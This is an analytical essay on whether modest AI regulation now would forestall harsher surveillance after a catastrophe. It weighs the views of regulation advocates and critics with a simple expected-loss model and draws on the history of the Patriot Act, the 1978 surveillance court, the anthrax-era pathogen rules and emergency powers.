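An agreement that only postpones dangerous models gives civil libertarians little reason to support it, unless they expect something worse without it. Many supporters of regulation say they should. A country that suffers an AI catastrophe may accept measures nobody would vote for today, so on this view some oversight now protects liberty later. The argument has three premises:

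1. A catastrophe would create public demand for severe surveillance.
2. Modest oversight makes a catastrophe less likely, or makes the government's response better aimed.
3. Modest oversight does not itself supply the tools of a crackdown.

### Who makes the argument

Bostrom expects that in his "easy nukes" scenario, after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if this would prevent another attack. He expects a panopticon would also be widely popular by then. He thinks that without such attacks to serve as a warning, the will to act may never appear.

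He adds that a well-intentioned surveillance project started in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a more dangerous one started in a crisis. That is a poor argument for modest oversight, because he is talking about the surveillance system itself.

In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within 18 months. It warned that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that held back progress without preventing AI risks. Surveillance is not among the harms it mentions, so the paper makes only part of the case that modest oversight now prevents harsher surveillance later. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it offered its own safety policy as a prototype for the law.

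Events have partly borne out the warning. In May 2026 the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* complained that the White House was dropping its light-touch approach. The export order against Anthropic, an improvised use of power, followed two weeks later. But California's transparency law was already in force, and it did not prevent the federal order.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, come closest to making the whole argument. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while they hire experts, test models, protect whistleblowers and collect reports from developers. They argue that a better-informed government will need a less heavy-handed response in an emergency. The burden on companies can be small. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email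 each every few months.

Winter and Bullock deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because a government could abuse them to entrench itself or punish its enemies. But Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, summarised their advice as investing now in tools that governments "might need in a future crisis", and a civil libertarian will ask what else governments could use those tools for.

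Other supporters also want the emergency powers. The Progressive's *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026) calls for legal authority to shut down a dangerous system immediately, and for crisis laws that legislators can pass as soon as "the political window opens". Lawmakers might write a better law before a crisis than during one, but they would still vote on it during the crisis, when hardly anyone would dare to object.

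In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and he wants foundations laid now so that it can "ramp up" its response faster as new dangers appear. A later crackdown could build on the power to block models. But he would also ban the government from buying Americans' data from private companies for bulk analysis, so a crackdown could not rely on those purchases.

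### Who rejects it

Bullock (2026) himself raises the libertarian objection that building up the government's capacity to regulate may look like "giving the government a hammer" and promising that it won't invent reasons to use it. He admits that he can't rule out abuse, but expects companies and the public to benefit from more competent regulation.

A Lawfare essay on AI companions argues, by contrast, that lawmakers are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long, and that mistaken laws outlast the technology they were written for. This is convincing for AI companions, because a legislature can watch the harm develop and then respond, but less convincing for an engineered pathogen.

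A crackdown may not require a catastrophe. In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a forum post of short fictional stories, a hit film about AI killing everyone frightens the United States into closing its AI laboratories and banning links between more than a handful of H100s. *Warning shots*, another forum post, treats the same possibility as good news, arguing that lesser incidents or even public statements could persuade governments to act. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting users, which suggests in a small way that an event far short of a catastrophe can be enough. If so, preventing catastrophes would prevent only some crackdowns.

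Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept that neglect now could force harsher measures later, but they would prevent this by means other than controlling who may have a powerful model. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, says that such controls will keep escalating because open-weight models are only months behind the leading models. A government that starts by restricting releases would have to restrict open weights next, and perhaps the movement of researchers after that. They ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop.

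Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. For example, governments would help hospitals and schools repair vulnerable software, and have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA. Apart from the DNA screening, these measures require few records on people. But building resilience is slow and expensive, and they concede that American governments have been bad at it.

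### When oversight protects liberty

The disagreement is easier to judge if we write the argument as a sum. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe without oversight and *q* the chance with it. Let *H* be the liberty lost in a crackdown, *c* the liberty lost to the oversight itself, and *r* the extra liberty lost if the crackdown uses the oversight's tools.

Without oversight, the expected loss of liberty is *pH*. With oversight, people lose *c* for certain, and they lose *H* + *r* if the catastrophe happens anyway, so the expected loss is *c* + *q*(*H* + *r*). Oversight protects liberty when this second figure is smaller, which is the same as:

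(*p* − *q*)*H* > *c* + *qr*

Suppose that *p* is 10%, *q* is 7%, *H* is 100, *c* is 1 and *r* is 20. The left side is then 3 and the right side is 2.4, so oversight protects liberty. If *r* is 40, the right side rises to 3.8 and oversight does more harm than good. The two sides are equal when *r* is about 29. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can measure liberty in points or knows the chance of an AI catastrophe.

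To meet the same condition, oversight must bring the chance of catastrophe below the level given in the table, which keeps *p* at 10% and *H* at 100.

| Liberty lost to oversight (*c*) | Extra loss from inherited tools (*r*) | Chance of catastrophe must fall from 10% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 9.9% |
| 1 | 20 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 40 | 6.4% |
| 3 | 60 | 4.4% |

A rule that imposes almost no burden and leaves behind nothing that could be used for harsher surveillance later is worth having even if it barely works. The measure in the last row would have to prevent more than half of all catastrophes to be worth having, and nobody has evidence that any AI rule can do that.

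If courts, legislators and the press would block half of any crackdown, *H* is 50 instead of 100. The left side of the condition then falls to 1.5, and oversight that was worthwhile at 2.4 no longer is. The prevention argument is therefore weaker in countries whose institutions already restrain the government. It looks stronger where nothing restrains the government, but such governments are also the most likely to misuse whatever oversight leaves behind.

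Limiting emergency powers may also do more for liberty than overseeing AI. In the example, oversight with *r* at 20 reduces the expected loss from 10 to 9.4, while halving *H* reduces it to 5.

American law already contains some limits of this kind. The Civitas Institute, writing about proposals to vet AI models before release, cites the Supreme Court's 1952 decision that President Truman could not seize the steel mills during the Korean War. The Court ruled within two months of the seizure, which is fast for a court, but the export controls on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days.

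Oversight might reduce *H*, as Winter and Bullock hope, if officials who understand AI respond more precisely. If their knowledge cut the loss in a crackdown from 100 to 70, oversight would be worthwhile even with *r* at 40, because the expected loss would be 8.7 instead of 10.

The condition counts only liberty and leaves out the lives that oversight might save. Many people would accept some loss of liberty to prevent mass deaths, even without the argument that modest oversight now prevents harsher surveillance later. That argument is meant for people who would otherwise reject the oversight.

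### What followed the September 2001 attacks

President Bush signed the Patriot Act on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The Senate had passed it 98 to 1 and the House 357 to 66. Officials had asked for some of its powers in the 1990s without success, so they had proposals ready when the attacks made them politically possible. This is good evidence that a catastrophe creates demand for surveillance, and that governments respond with whatever proposals are available.

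Section 215 of the Patriot Act shows how a crackdown can expand an existing, narrower power. In 1998 Congress let the FBI obtain records from four kinds of business, including hotels and car-rental companies, if it had specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign agent. Section 215 extended this power to "any tangible things" held by anyone and removed the need for specific facts about the person. In 2006 the government persuaded a secret court that Section 215 covered the records of most phone calls in the United States.

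The National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting these records since October 2001 on the president's authority alone. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what people said. An analyst could start with a suspect's number and follow its contacts for three steps. If every phone was in touch with 75 others and none of their contacts overlapped, a single search would cover about 430,000 numbers.

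Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme to the public in June 2013 by leaking documents. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had not found "a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The board identified one case in seven years in which the records helped find a terrorist, according to Perez (2014), but believed the police would have caught that suspect anyway.

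Three of the board's five members also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, according to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. One of their reasons, which the board repeated in a later report, was that another statute barred phone companies from giving customers' records to the government except in listed circumstances, which did not include a Section 215 order.

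A year after advising that the programme end, the board recorded the status of that advice as "Not implemented" (Common Dreams, 2015). Congress banned bulk collection in June 2015, and the NSA stopped that November. The programme had lasted 14 years. For most of that time the public did not know about it, so it could not object.

The attacks are also a case where modest prevention might have worked. In 2001 a hijacker could force his way into an airliner's cockpit. The government required reinforced doors by April 2003. If it had done so a few years earlier, the attackers might never have reached the controls, though nobody can prove this. Without the attacks, Congress would have had no reason to pass the Patriot Act in 45 days. Reinforcing doors also doesn't require collecting records on passengers, so the example favours the kind of prevention Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

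### The surveillance court of 1978

Congress had tried to restrain surveillance in calmer times. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee revealed that the FBI and NSA had spied on Martin Luther King and on opponents of the Vietnam War. Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created a court whose judges had to approve wiretaps for foreign intelligence inside the United States.

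In October 2001 President Bush bypassed that court by authorising the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without a court order. The *New York Times* disclosed this in December 2005, and in 2008 Congress wrote a broader version into law as Section 702. This lets the NSA target foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and in doing so the NSA also collects Americans' messages with them.

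The 1978 law still had some effect. In March 2004 senior Justice Department officials decided that part of President Bush's surveillance programme was unlawful and prepared to resign. Bush changed the programme, and the NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk until the court approved the collection that July. Without the statute, the officials' case would have been much weaker.

The court also caught some violations. In early 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had been checking each day's new phone records against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 (11%) of which met the required standard of suspicion. For several months afterwards the NSA needed the court's approval for each number it searched, except in emergencies.

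But the court's approval also made the phone programme look lawful. Its order came up for renewal about every 90 days, according to *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014), a blog post that reproduces the board's summary. The judges, who normally heard only from the government, renewed it for years, and none published an opinion explaining its legal basis until after the leak. The 1978 law probably made the crackdown somewhat milder, but the court it created also authorised part of that crackdown.

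### Pathogen rules before and after the anthrax letters

Laboratory rules better support the idea that early oversight improves a later response. In 1995 a member of a white supremacist group in Ohio ordered plague bacteria by mail. Congress passed a law the next year, and from 1997 laboratories had to register before they sent or received any pathogen on an official list, though those that only stored these pathogens did not have to register.

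In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Patriot Act then banned possession of listed pathogens by several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions and most citizens of countries the United States considered sponsors of terrorism. A June 2002 law required any laboratory that possessed the pathogens to register, and required the government to check everyone with access to them.

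A modest rule about shipments had become a system of checks on individuals within nine months of the letters. Civil libertarians can fairly cite this as an example of oversight expanding. But the checks applied only to people who worked with dangerous pathogens, because Congress already had a list of the pathogens and an agency that knew the laboratories. In *World at Risk* (2008), a federal commission led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent put the number of people cleared for access at nearly 15,000. The phone programme, which responded to a danger with no such obvious boundary, covered nearly everyone.

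The new rules may not have made the country much safer. The FBI concluded in 2010 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had worked with anthrax for years. Ivins died in 2008 without standing trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, registering laboratories and checking for criminal records would probably not have stopped him.

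Bostrom points out two remaining gaps in the rules. A bad actor can look for a country with weaker ones, and the rules focus on samples of microbes, although information is increasingly the greater worry. The second gap is a problem for AI oversight because, while a government can keep a list of people who handle anthrax without affecting anyone else, it can only find out who has dangerous information by looking at what people read or ask.

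### Whether emergency powers outlast the emergency

The size of *H* depends on how long a crackdown lasts. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows like a ratchet. In a war or depression, the public demands action and officials take on new powers. When the crisis ends, they give up only some of those powers, because agencies and the people who benefit from them defend what they have gained, and everyone else gets used to it. Government therefore enters the next crisis with more power than it had before the last one.

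Researchers have mostly tested this kind of claim on spending, which is easy to measure. Rasler and Thompson (1985) examined Britain, the United States, France and Japan and found that global wars tended to raise spending and taxes permanently, while the effects of smaller wars were mostly temporary. The size of the lasting increase varies a great deal. American federal spending rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to 43% in 1944, then fell to about 11% by 1948.

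Higgs would reply that spending figures leave out most of what matters, because a government can keep a power after the spending falls. Employers began deducting income tax from most Americans' wages in 1943 to help pay for the war, and they still do. In 1973 a Senate committee found 470 provisions of federal law that gave the government extraordinary powers in a national emergency, and noted that the country had been in one continuously since 1933.

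The record on surveillance is mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan connect the growth of the FBI's surveillance to the wave of terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite, but they describe how courts and presidents eventually undid restrictions on encryption. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, a senator introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime.

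The ratchet is therefore strong but not inevitable. Governments do give powers back, but usually after many years and often only because of a leak, a lawsuit or an expiry date. This makes *H* large, which strengthens the case for prevention. It also makes *r* large, because any tool that oversight creates will probably still exist when a frightened government looks for one.

### What keeps the inherited tools weak

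Keeping no records on individuals is the most reliable protection. Once the NSA held everyone's phone records, only its own search rules limited their further use, and it broke those rules. If a state instead holds safety plans and test results from a few AI companies, a later government cannot search them for dissidents. It would have to start collecting personal data, which would take time and give opponents a new program to challenge.

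This doesn't protect people against centralised control, such as a power to block AI models. Amodei would confine that power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism. A narrow list helps, although a future government could still interpret a word like "cyberattack" too broadly.

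Expiry dates are less reliable, and their effect depends largely on who can renew the power. A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. The surveillance court renewed its order on phone records more than 35 times in nine years.

Expiry dates that require a vote in Congress have worked better, but not well. Sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Section 215 was one of the two that stayed temporary, so Congress had to revisit it after the Snowden leak. Its broad powers lapsed in March 2020.

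Section 702 shows the same kind of leverage. Guariglia's *Keep Pushing* (2026) reports that in April 2026 legislators from both parties refused a long renewal and held out for a rule requiring the FBI to get a warrant before looking at Americans' messages. They won ten more days to negotiate. By June 12, attempts at another temporary extension had failed and the law was about to expire, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). But CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) noted a debate over what a lapse would mean. An AI law could avoid that uncertainty by setting a date for deleting the files as well as one for ending the power to collect them.

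Winter and Bullock want regulators to be able to update definitions without waiting for legislators. An expiry date would offer little protection if an agency could widen the rule in the meantime. Congress could let the agency narrow the rule on its own, but require a congressional vote before the agency extends it to smaller developers or collects new kinds of information.

To be effective, an independent review board also needs leadership, members and authority, not just a good report. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), given to Congress by the oversight board's chairman, describes the board as an independent agency within the executive branch. The board had no full-time chairman until May 2013, a month before the Snowden leak, so it did little to restrain the phone programme in its early years. It also had no power to make the NSA follow its advice. In January 2025 President Trump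 removed three members, leaving the board without enough people to issue official reports.

Boards of this kind may become even weaker. A reader's comment beneath Bullock's article points out that on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. A board is a poor check on a president who can dismiss its members. Judges keep their posts whoever is in power, so they would be better reviewers of AI oversight, provided they hear from someone other than the government and publish their reasons.
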